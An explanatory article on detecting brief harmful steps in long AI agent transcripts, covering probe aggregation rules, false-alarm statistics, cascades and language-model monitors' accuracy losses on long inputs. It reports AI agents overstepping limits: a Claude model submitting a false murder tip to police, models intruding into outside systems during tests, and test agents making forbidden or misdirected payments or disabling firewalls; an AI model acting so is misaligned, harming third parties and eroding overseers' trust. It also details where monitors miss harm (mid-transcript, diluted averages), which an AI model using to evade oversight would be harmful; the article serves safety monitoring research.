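# Detecting brief harmful steps in long AI agent transcripts: the statistics of monitoring

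## What is a transcript monitor looking for, and how can it err?

Transcript monitoring means checking the records of AI agents for harmful actions. An agent is a language model that works through a task largely by itself, running commands, opening web pages, editing files, and using the results to choose its next action. The software around the model logs all of this in a transcript. A monitor is any system that reads the transcript, or the model's internal activity, and scores it for harm. This is hard mainly because a session can run to hundreds of thousands of words while the harmful part may be one command. A monitor that averages over the whole session can miss that command because the rest of the session outweighs it. Testing every word separately will raise false alarms by chance.

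The harmful part of a transcript can be small, as an incident from the summer of 2026 shows. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller AI models, by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking the public for information on unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip on a real case at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and described a sighting near the street named on the page, but there was no witness. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

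Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the late discovery to the order of Anthropic's review of old test transcripts, which began in July with the cybersecurity tests and reached "lower-risk" tasks last. The case is therefore poor evidence that a monitor read the transcript and overlooked the tip, but it does suggest that nothing in place at the time would have caught the tip when the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned off internet access in its internal tests until its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

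According to ABC News, the test instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything "destructive", but did not forbid submitting a form. A monitor that checked only for broken instructions might well not have flagged the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nonetheless lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among the unintended actions the company found. Someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can measure how often a monitor misses it.

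### Tokens, steps and transcripts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. A step is one action by the agent, usually a tool call (a request to run a command, fetch a page or change a file) with the text around it. The transcript contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where the developer can see it, and every tool call with its result.

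The results take up much of the transcript. When an agent opens a source file of 2,000 lines, the whole file, perhaps 20,000 tokens, may enter the transcript, and a test run can print a log just as long. Five hundred steps averaging 1,000 tokens add up to half a million tokens, or about 375,000 words. Coding sessions now often exceed that, because agents can work on one task for hours and read a great deal as they go. In a transcript that long, the false tip's roughly thirty words would be less than one ten-thousandth of the text.

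A monitor may also have to search a great many transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It left out a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, and a fourth incident was found only in August, when staff were gathering records for the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

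The fourth incident and the police tip stayed hidden because the search had not yet reached the right transcript. Better scoring cannot fix that. Statistics can address only the errors a monitor makes on transcripts it examines.

### Language models and probes as monitors

The more familiar kind of monitor is a second language model. Its operator gives it the transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for, and asks for a verdict or a score. The operator can easily change the target by rewriting the prompt, and the monitor's output can include reasons that a human reviewer can check. But this kind of monitor is expensive. If it is as capable as the agent, having it read everything can double the cost of running the agent. Language-model monitors also miss harmful actions more often as transcripts get longer.

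A probe is a small classifier that runs on the activations of the agent's own model, which are the numbers the model computes for each token at each of its layers. Developers collect activations from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and train the probe to tell the two apart. The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If x_j is the list of activations at token j and w is the list of learned weights, the token's score is w · x_j, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. An aggregation rule then combines the token scores into one score for the transcript.

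Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models that read the same requests. The probe they selected for further study and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short attack requests. On ordinary short requests, the probe gave false alarms 0.7% of the time and the language model 0.3%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. These figures concern what users typed, so they may not carry over to what agents do, but they make it plausible that a very small classifier can be nearly as accurate as a large one. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of a commercial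 model normally lacks.

The two kinds of monitor can also be combined. Kramár and colleagues used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

When a monitor runs also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also runs monitors over past transcripts. Such a monitor could have found the false tip sooner but could not have stopped it from going out.

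### Three shapes of harm

Harm can lie in a transcript in different patterns, and a method that suits one pattern may be nearly useless for another.

*Scattered tokens.* Suppose an agent edits dozens of configuration files and, in three of them, changes a setting from "private" to "public". The harmful part is three tokens, far apart, among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The surrounding tokens provide little evidence of the harm, so a monitor has to detect either that one token has an extreme score or that the transcript has slightly more high scores than expected.

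A harmful step may be *one short run* of tokens. For example, a single command that uploads a user's files to a stranger's server may take forty consecutive tokens. The text of the false tip is also a short run. Even if no single token stands out, forty moderately high scores in a row are unlikely to arise by chance, so adding up scores over short windows can help a monitor detect the run.

Harm can be spread over many steps. An agent might copy a password into a temporary file, install a networking tool an hour later, and near the end schedule a nightly job that uses both. An honest engineer could do any one of these things. The evidence of harm is in the combination, so there may be no single step with a high score.

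Kramár and colleagues have some evidence on the spread-out pattern, from conversations that open with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and turn openly malicious over several exchanges. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these, up from 8.58% of the short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose only to 13.51%. The probe's verdict is based on the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so its miss rate would be expected to rise more when the evidence is spread out. But the two sets of requests also differ in other ways. And because these conversations eventually become explicit, an agent whose every step looked innocent would probably be harder to catch than these figures suggest.

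Real cases do not always fit one pattern. The false tip is one short run of text, but it was harmful because it was typed into a real police department's page about a real killing. The same words in a practice form would have harmed nobody, and a monitor that saw only those thirty words could not have distinguished the two cases. Both language models and probes can in principle take account of such context, since a model's activations at one token depend on the tokens before it.

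### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hypothetical monitor gives each step a *score* from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious steps. A command that lists the files in a folder might get 3, and one that deletes the backups might get 93. The operator sets the *threshold*, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, at 90.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items the monitor flags. If 10 of 10,000 harmless steps score 90 or more, the rate is 0.1% per step. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items the monitor fails to flag. If 10 of 50 harmful steps score below 90, the rate is 20% per step. Both rates need a unit because a false-alarm rate per step can differ greatly from one per transcript.

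Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, reasoning that real attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would disturb many innocent users. They weighted false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, less than half as heavily as misses. With other weights, the same probe would have had different error rates.

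The *null distribution* describes how scores fall when nothing harmful is present. For the invented monitor, we can estimate it from the scores of the 10,000 harmless steps. Perhaps half score below 12, 99% score below 70, and 0.1% score 90 or higher. The *p-value* of an observed score is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as high. A step that scores 90 therefore has a p-value of 0.001. If only 2 of the 10,000 steps score 97 or higher, a score of 97 has a p-value of 0.0002. P-values put different monitors on a common scale, so we can compare a probe's output of 4.1 with a language model's rating of 85.

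A p-value of 0.001 means that one harmless step in a thousand scores at least as high as the flagged step. People often misread it as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the flagged step is harmless. That chance also depends on how common harmful steps are, which the p-value doesn't reflect.

### Many tests, many chances to be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step sounds strict, but the monitor applies it at every step. Suppose that a harmless transcript has m steps, that each has probability a of a false alarm, and that the steps are independent of one another. A single step stays quiet with probability 1 − a, and all m stay quiet with probability (1 − a)^m. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

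1 − (1 − a)^m.

With a = 0.001 and m = 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If one alarm is enough to flag the transcript, the monitor flags nearly two thirds of all harmless sessions of that length. Testing every token makes matters much worse:

| False-alarm rate per test | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 500,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
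| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 39% |

Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests the *family-wise error rate*. In the example, the family is the 1,000 steps of one transcript and the rate is 63%. If a monitor flags a transcript whenever any step crosses the threshold, this rate is also its false-alarm rate for harmless transcripts of that length.

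The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence or file, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and false alarms come in bunches. The average number of false alarms per transcript is still m times a, but bunching concentrates them in fewer transcripts, so the true family-wise rate is often lower than the formula gives. The family-wise rate cannot exceed m times a, however the scores depend on each other.

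That bound suggests a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable family-wise error rate by the number of tests. Keeping that rate at 5% over 1,000 steps allows each step a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Over 500,000 tokens, the allowed rate per token is one in ten million. Lower false-alarm rates require a higher threshold, which causes more misses because a harmful step must outscore almost every harmless one. The threshold is also hard to estimate, because the 10,000 harmless steps behind the invented monitor are too few to locate a score that one harmless step in 20,000 would reach.

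The family-wise rate is a demanding standard for an organisation that reviews millions of transcripts and can tolerate some wasted effort. The *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, suits such an organisation better. The FDR can be very high even when the false-alarm rate is low. If ten of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor that flags 0.1% of the harmless ones and misses 20% of the harmful ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones, an FDR of about 99%.

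## How do thousands of token scores become one verdict?

The verdict on a transcript depends heavily on the aggregation rule that combines a probe's token scores. On long texts, one rule can miss nearly every attack and another can flag most harmless requests.

Let n be the number of tokens and z_j the score of token j. Suppose that harmless scores are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one harmless token in 44 then scores above 2, and one in 740 above 3. Real scores are messier, but this simple case explains most of what happens as transcripts get longer.

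### Averaging all the scores

The mean, (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)/n, gives every token the same weight. One harmful token that scores s above the rest raises the mean by s/n. If s is 10, a gap that would practically never occur by chance, the mean rises by 0.01 over 1,000 tokens and by 0.00001 over a million.

Chance variation in the mean also shrinks with length, but only in proportion to 1/√n. It is about 0.03 over 1,000 tokens and 0.001 over a million, so the harmful token moves the longer transcript's mean by a hundredth of the chance variation. For a 50% chance of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, the token would have to score about 74 in the shorter transcript and 2,300 in the longer one.

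The mean works well when the evidence is spread across the whole transcript. If every token in the million scored 0.0023 higher than usual, the mean would have the same even chance of detecting the difference. This may be why averaging does well on some tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six aggregation rules on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The mean did nearly as well as the best rules, while the maximum came close only on one medical dataset. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Even their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language model caught 55%.

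An operator can reduce dilution by leaving out tokens that cannot carry evidence. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that formatting markers, which are identical in every conversation, made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, and removed them because they were diluting the signal. An operator could likewise average over only the text the agent wrote and skip the files it opened. That might shorten the text tenfold, but the mean would still miss a single harmful token, because one score barely changes an average over even 100,000 tokens.

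### Learning which tokens to weight

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two lists of learned numbers, q and v. With x_j again standing for the activations at token j, q · x_j is the token's attention score, which sets its weight, and v · x_j is the value it contributes. The probe's output is

Σ_j e^(q · x_j) (v · x_j) / Σ_j e^(q · x_j).

Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called softmax.

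Suppose the harmful token's attention score is higher than all the others by a margin D, and the other n − 1 are equal. Its weight is then

e^D / (e^D + n − 1).

The harmful token gets half the weight when D equals ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. This requirement is much easier to meet than the mean's, since going from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles the margin needed. But training on short texts doesn't push the probe towards a margin of 13.8. A probe with a margin of 6.9 would give the harmful token half the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in a text of a million.

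McKenzie and colleagues also tried a simpler version, the softmax probe, which has only one list of learned numbers. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(z_j/φ), where φ is a constant called the temperature, so tokens with higher scores count more. A very high temperature makes this rule equivalent to the mean, and a temperature near zero makes it equivalent to the maximum. They chose a φ of 5, at which a token would have to outscore the rest by about 35 to get half the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens.

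Attention can also go to the wrong tokens, even in short texts. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. They also found that harmless text around a harmful request could lower the score, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

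Length also affects an attention probe that runs while the agent is working. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update its output token by token, storing only the current average and the sum of the exponentials. A harmful command early in a session might dominate that average for a while, then fade as harmless tokens accumulate. An operator who looks only at the final value would miss it. Raising the alarm whenever the running value crosses the threshold is safer, but longer sessions then have more chances for a false alarm.

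### Attention inside the model

A probe can also leave most of the aggregation to the language model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ended each prompt with a question asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and scored only the last token. This can work because the model's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The probe did about as well as one based on a moving average. A probe based on the mean did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison.

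The model's attention layers also use softmax, so the same arithmetic applies to them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores across n tokens. Each token's weight then lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so if δ has a fixed upper limit, every weight falls towards zero as n grows. The paper also proves that δ has such a limit in any standard transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) with a fixed vocabulary.

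To see the effect, they trained a small network with one attention layer to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, but fell to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

How soon this matters in a real model depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and found an average δ of 5.69 across its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. With that gap, one token can get at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.03% among a million. But the largest δ in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would allow one token up to 72% of the weight even among a million, and one head in the larger Gemma 7B reached 32.74. The theorem therefore allows for the possibility that some heads can find a single command in a very long transcript, though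 no model can do so at every length.

Most proposed remedies sharpen the weights. Veličković and colleagues lower the temperature when the weights are too even, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384 items. They call this an ad hoc fix. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) sets the temperature by how much the items in a sample differ, so the weights are sharper when the items are nearly alike. Others multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of n, the number of tokens. A token with margin D then gets a weight of n^D/(n^D + n − 1), which stays above one half at any length if D is greater than 1.

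The drawback of sharpening is that it multiplies chance differences between scores as well as real ones. *SSA* (2025) describes how softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token when the gaps between scores are large, whether or not that token is relevant. An attention layer behaves more like a rule that takes the maximum as its weights get sharper.

Dilution inside the model probably does less damage to a probe that scores every token than to a monitor that judges only at the end of the transcript. The per-token probe can use the activations at the harmful token itself, where the evidence is not yet diluted. A probe that reads only the last token, or a language model that answers a question at the end, depends on the model's attention to carry the evidence forward.

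### Taking the highest score

Taking the maximum, max_j z_j, avoids dilution. A harmful token that scores 10 gives the transcript a score of at least 10, however long the transcript is. But harmless transcripts tend to score higher as they get longer, because more tokens mean more chances for an extreme value. Under the normal assumption, the highest of 1,000 harmless scores is typically about 3.2, and the highest of a million is about 4.8.

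The earlier formula for many independent tests gives the threshold at which 99% of harmless transcripts pass without a false alarm, which is about 4.3 for 1,000 tokens and 5.6 for a million. If an operator sets the threshold at 4.3 on short texts and then applies it to million-token transcripts, about ten tokens should exceed it in each harmless transcript. Fewer than one harmless transcript in 20,000 would pass without an alarm.

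Raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 would fix this, with little loss of sensitivity considering that the text is a thousand times longer. So if scores are normally distributed, the maximum still works well on long transcripts, provided the threshold is adjusted for length. If extreme scores are more common than the normal distribution implies, the threshold has to rise further. With exponentially distributed scores, for example, it would go from 11.5 to 18.4. Choosing the right threshold requires scores from real harmless transcripts.

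Comparisons at a single length can hide this problem. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests probes that detect false statements in long answers by language models. On the model Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the mean in AUC grew from 8.1 percentage points with answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 with answers of up to 1,024. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The growing lead is consistent with dilution. But AUC involves no threshold, so it is unaffected if all the scores rise with length, whereas such a rise does affect a monitor that applies one threshold to transcripts of every length.

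### Averaging over short stretches

A compromise is to average the scores within each short run of neighbouring tokens and then take the highest average. A single stray token then has less effect, and tokens outside a run don't dilute its average.

The *exponential moving average* (EMA) does this with a running value:

E_j = α z_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1), starting from E_0 = 0.

The transcript's score is the highest E_j. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. A lone token with score s raises E_j by s/2, and four such tokens in a row raise it by 15/16 of s. The averaging also reduces chance variation to about 58% of its single-token level. As a result, EMA is slightly worse than the maximum token score at detecting one isolated high-scoring token and considerably better at detecting a run of several.

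A *rolling window* gives equal weight to a fixed number of tokens w:

max_t (z_(t−w+1) + … + z_t)/w.

McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. This method is a form of scan statistic. It works well when the harm fills the window, as the 40-token upload command does in the earlier example, but a single harmful token contributes only s/40 to the window's average.

The rolling attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a softmax-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest result. Each token shares weight with nine others instead of a million, so a margin of 2.2 over the others is enough to get half the weight, however long the transcript is. The probe still takes a maximum over nearly n windows, so longer transcripts should produce more false alarms.

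Short averages can help in training too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to stop Claude from giving out information about weapons of mass destruction. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning.

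They changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single unusual activation could not flag an exchange, and they weighted the training error mostly toward the places where that average was highest. The probe could then score the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless without a large penalty. They tested the result on about 7,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together worked best. When running the trained probe, they replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number.

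### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues ran the most direct test of these rules on very long prompts. They trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, and set the thresholds on other short prompts. Then they applied the probes, with the same thresholds, to prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

Each long harmless prompt was an ordinary coding request with whole code repositories on related subjects added before or after it. The long attacks were built the same way from requests for help with cyberattacks, with the harmful request placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

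Most of the probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, which produces a new list of numbers y_j for each token. They also have several heads, each with its own learned numbers. The attention probe adds up the heads' weighted averages. The hard-maximum probe, which the paper calls MultiMax, takes the highest value of v_h · y_j for each head h and adds up the results:

Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

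| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Hard maximum, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
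| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean and the attention probe were reasonably good at detecting short attacks but missed most of the long ones, as expected from dilution. Their false-alarm rates on long prompts were very low only because almost nothing could raise an average over so many tokens above the threshold. The paper says the attention probe raised too many false alarms on long inputs, but its results show no false alarms and many misses.

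The 20-head maximum failed in the opposite way. It caught every long attack but also flagged four fifths of the harmless long prompts. More heads probably made this worse, because the total includes one maximum per head and each maximum tends to rise with length. The same design with ten heads flagged 7.76% of the harmless long prompts. However, hard-maximum probes varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, so the gap between 10 and 20 heads is uncertain.

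The rolling attention probe avoided both extremes. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts, although its training had included no long prompts. The differences among the best probes are small in absolute terms. Nearly all the miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231, which suggests a test set of about that size. In that case, 3.03% would be seven missed attacks.

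Training on long prompts also worked, cutting the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. Softmax weighting can therefore work on a million tokens if the probe is trained on texts of that length. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out. A better aggregation rule is much cheaper for a developer who wants to retrain often or compare many designs.

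Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at variants of the hard maximum on its own. The final design missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts. The search had used some long prompts as feedback, so this is a weaker test of how well a design handles unfamiliar lengths.

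Some of the false alarms occurred because the thresholds were low. When Kramár and colleagues raised them by giving missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the 20-head maximum flagged 23.40% of the long harmless prompts instead of 82.14%. It still missed under 1% of the long attacks, but it missed 18.33% of the short ones, up from 9.51%. With a single threshold for all lengths, reducing false alarms on long prompts means missing more short attacks.

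It is harder to tell how many of the false alarms are due to length itself. The long prompts also differed in content from the training prompts, since whole repositories do not fit into a short prompt, and a probe may misjudge code of a kind it was not trained on. A rough calculation suggests that the number of chances for a false alarm does not fully explain the results. It assumes that short prompts are 10,000 tokens long, the upper limit for the short attacks, and that false alarms occur independently along the text. On prompts ninety times as long, the rolling attention probe's false alarm rate would then rise from 0.7% to about 47%, but the actual rate was 1.23%. For the 20-head maximum, the calculation gives 64%, and the actual rate was 82.14%. The number of chances could account for most of the second result, but it greatly overpredicts the first. Testing the same probes at several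 intermediate lengths, with similar contents throughout, would help to separate the effects of length and content.

The study's tests also differ from agent monitoring. Every attack was a user's prompt that contained a complete, explicit harmful request, whereas an agent's harmful step may look much like the steps around it. The harmful request was also never deep in the middle of the text, except when the last repository happened to be long. The results are therefore good evidence that aggregation can make an otherwise adequate probe fail, but weaker evidence about how often a rolling attention probe would miss a harmful command in an agent's real work.

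### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

In a cascade, a probe leaves the uncertain cases to a language model. In the one Kramár and colleagues built, prompts that score below a lower threshold count as harmless, prompts above an upper threshold count as attacks, and the language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade did better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

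A cascade of a probe and a language model can outperform either one alone because the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved results even with some language models that were worse than the probe. With the strongest model they tried, the cascade did almost as well as the model alone and used much less compute.

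In their study of moving-average probes, Cunningham and colleagues found that putting such a probe in front of a large classifier cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a month's trial on real traffic, its probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on ended in a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers.

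These savings depend on the first stage's aggregation rule. If the probe costs C_1 per transcript, the language model costs C_2, and the probe passes a fraction f of transcripts to the model, the average cost is C_1 + f × C_2. A first stage that behaved like the 20-head maximum would send the language model more than 80% of the longest harmless inputs, which cost the most to read. A first stage that used the mean would cost little, but it would keep nearly every long attack from reaching the language model.

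A rolling window also helps in a cascade because it locates the highest score. The operator could have the language model read only that passage, which would save most of the cost. But the model would then lack the context that can make a step harmful, as in the case of the false police tip.

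## How much do language-model monitors lose on long transcripts?

A language model that reads a whole transcript follows no explicit aggregation rule, but still has to find the harmful step among everything else. Many of the models tested do this less accurately as the text gets longer, though some lose almost no accuracy. In the tests of Gemini probes described above, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed no more attacks in prompts of 900,000 tokens than in short ones. But those attacks were explicit requests, mostly near one end of the prompt, and harmful actions in agents' transcripts have proved harder to find.

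This weakness also appears in tasks other than monitoring. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested language models on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and found that performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly. Agent transcripts can now be long enough for this to matter. In the test runs for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached its limit of one million tokens in 153 of 200 runs, though the newer Opus 5 did so in only 6 of 500.

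### Missed actions and where they lie

In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of coding agents. They built long transcripts in two ways. First, they took a harmless session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's own commands. The malicious command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. Second, they took transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, a subtler attack, and added harmless sessions either before the transcript or both before and after it.

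Each monitor answered yes or no when asked whether the transcript contained harmful actions. The prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to check past transcripts. Martin and Roger adjusted it for each model until the false-alarm rate on harmless transcripts was below 2%, but did not measure that rate precisely. Their comparisons of one model across transcript lengths are therefore more reliable than their comparisons between models.

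When 800,000 harmless tokens preceded the firewall attacks, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The models found the attached commands easily in short transcripts but had much more trouble at the longer length, where none caught all of them.

An operator can't work out from these ratios how many attacks a monitor would miss. A thirtyfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 30% or from 3% to 90%, and a twofold increase could be a rise from 2% to 4% or from 45% to 90%. Because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, the monitor with the largest increase, thirtyfold, must have missed at most one attack in 30 on the original transcripts.

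The position of the attack also mattered. With 500,000 harmless tokens before a firewall attack and 100,000 after it, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor without extended thinking (reasoning at length before giving a verdict). It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. When Martin and Roger moved an attached command to different places in a long transcript, it was again hardest to detect in the middle, especially without extended thinking. Diluted attention may contribute to these losses, but it would not by itself make detection worse in the middle than at the beginning.

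A test that adds harmless text only at the front leaves the attack near the end, just before the monitor gives its answer. Such a test will tend to underestimate how often the monitor misses attacks earlier in the transcript.

### When harmless sessions look suspicious

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that their monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores as the sessions got longer, until the scores no longer separated harmless sessions from harmful ones.

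The experiment used a task from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests in which an agent has an ordinary job and may also have a secret harmful one. In this task, the agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends, and pays them. The monitor is given the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its private reasoning, and rates how suspicious the session is on a scale from 1 to 5.

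Yang and colleagues inserted four kinds of violation:

- a payment to an email address that differs by one letter from the right one
- a payment to the wrong person when the user had named only a role, such as the logistics lead
- a large forbidden transfer split into three smaller ones
- a payment from a budget that the user had not allowed the agent to use

They lengthened the sessions with extra email and file searches, in six steps from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, and placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end. Each harmful session had a harmless twin without the violation. Their main measure, the suspicion gap, is

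Δ = mean score of harmful sessions − mean score of harmless sessions.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Δ fell to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for the mistyped address and the split transfer. For the wrong person and the forbidden budget, the monitor separated the two groups poorly at every length, so transcript length cannot be the main reason for the poor separation. The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction not to treat actions as suspicious merely because they lacked explicit authorisation. Under that instruction, a monitor could reasonably leave a payment from the wrong budget unflagged.

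Longer sessions also differed in content. Yang and colleagues measured how far the mix of tools in the lengthened sessions departed from that of the originals. For the mistyped address, this measure was 0.18 in sessions of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 0.91 in the next group. For the wrong person, it rose from 0 to 0.90. Harmless sessions began to score higher than harmful ones at about the length where the tool mix changed, so the monitor may have been reacting to an agent that kept searching emails and files for no clear reason. But the split-transfer sessions changed far less in content, and the gap between harmful and harmless scores collapsed there too, which suggests that length itself also has an effect.

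Each combination of length and position had only 20 sessions. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two independent averages of 20 sessions has a standard error of about 0.32, so a gap of less than about 0.6 in either direction could be due to chance. The evidence that the scores converge is therefore stronger than the evidence that harmless sessions end up scoring higher than harmful ones.

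Martin and Roger found more misses, and Yang and colleagues found more suspicion of harmless sessions, partly because they measured different things. Suppose a monitor's average suspicion score on short transcripts is 4 for harmful sessions and 2 for harmless ones, and the operator sets the threshold at 3. If both averages become 2 on long transcripts, the monitor misses most harmful sessions. If both become 4, it flags most harmless sessions, although the gap between the averages is zero in both cases. Martin and Roger chose prompts that kept false alarms rare, so a loss of accuracy was likely to appear as misses. Yang and colleagues set no threshold and compared average scores, which made a rise among harmless sessions easy to see.

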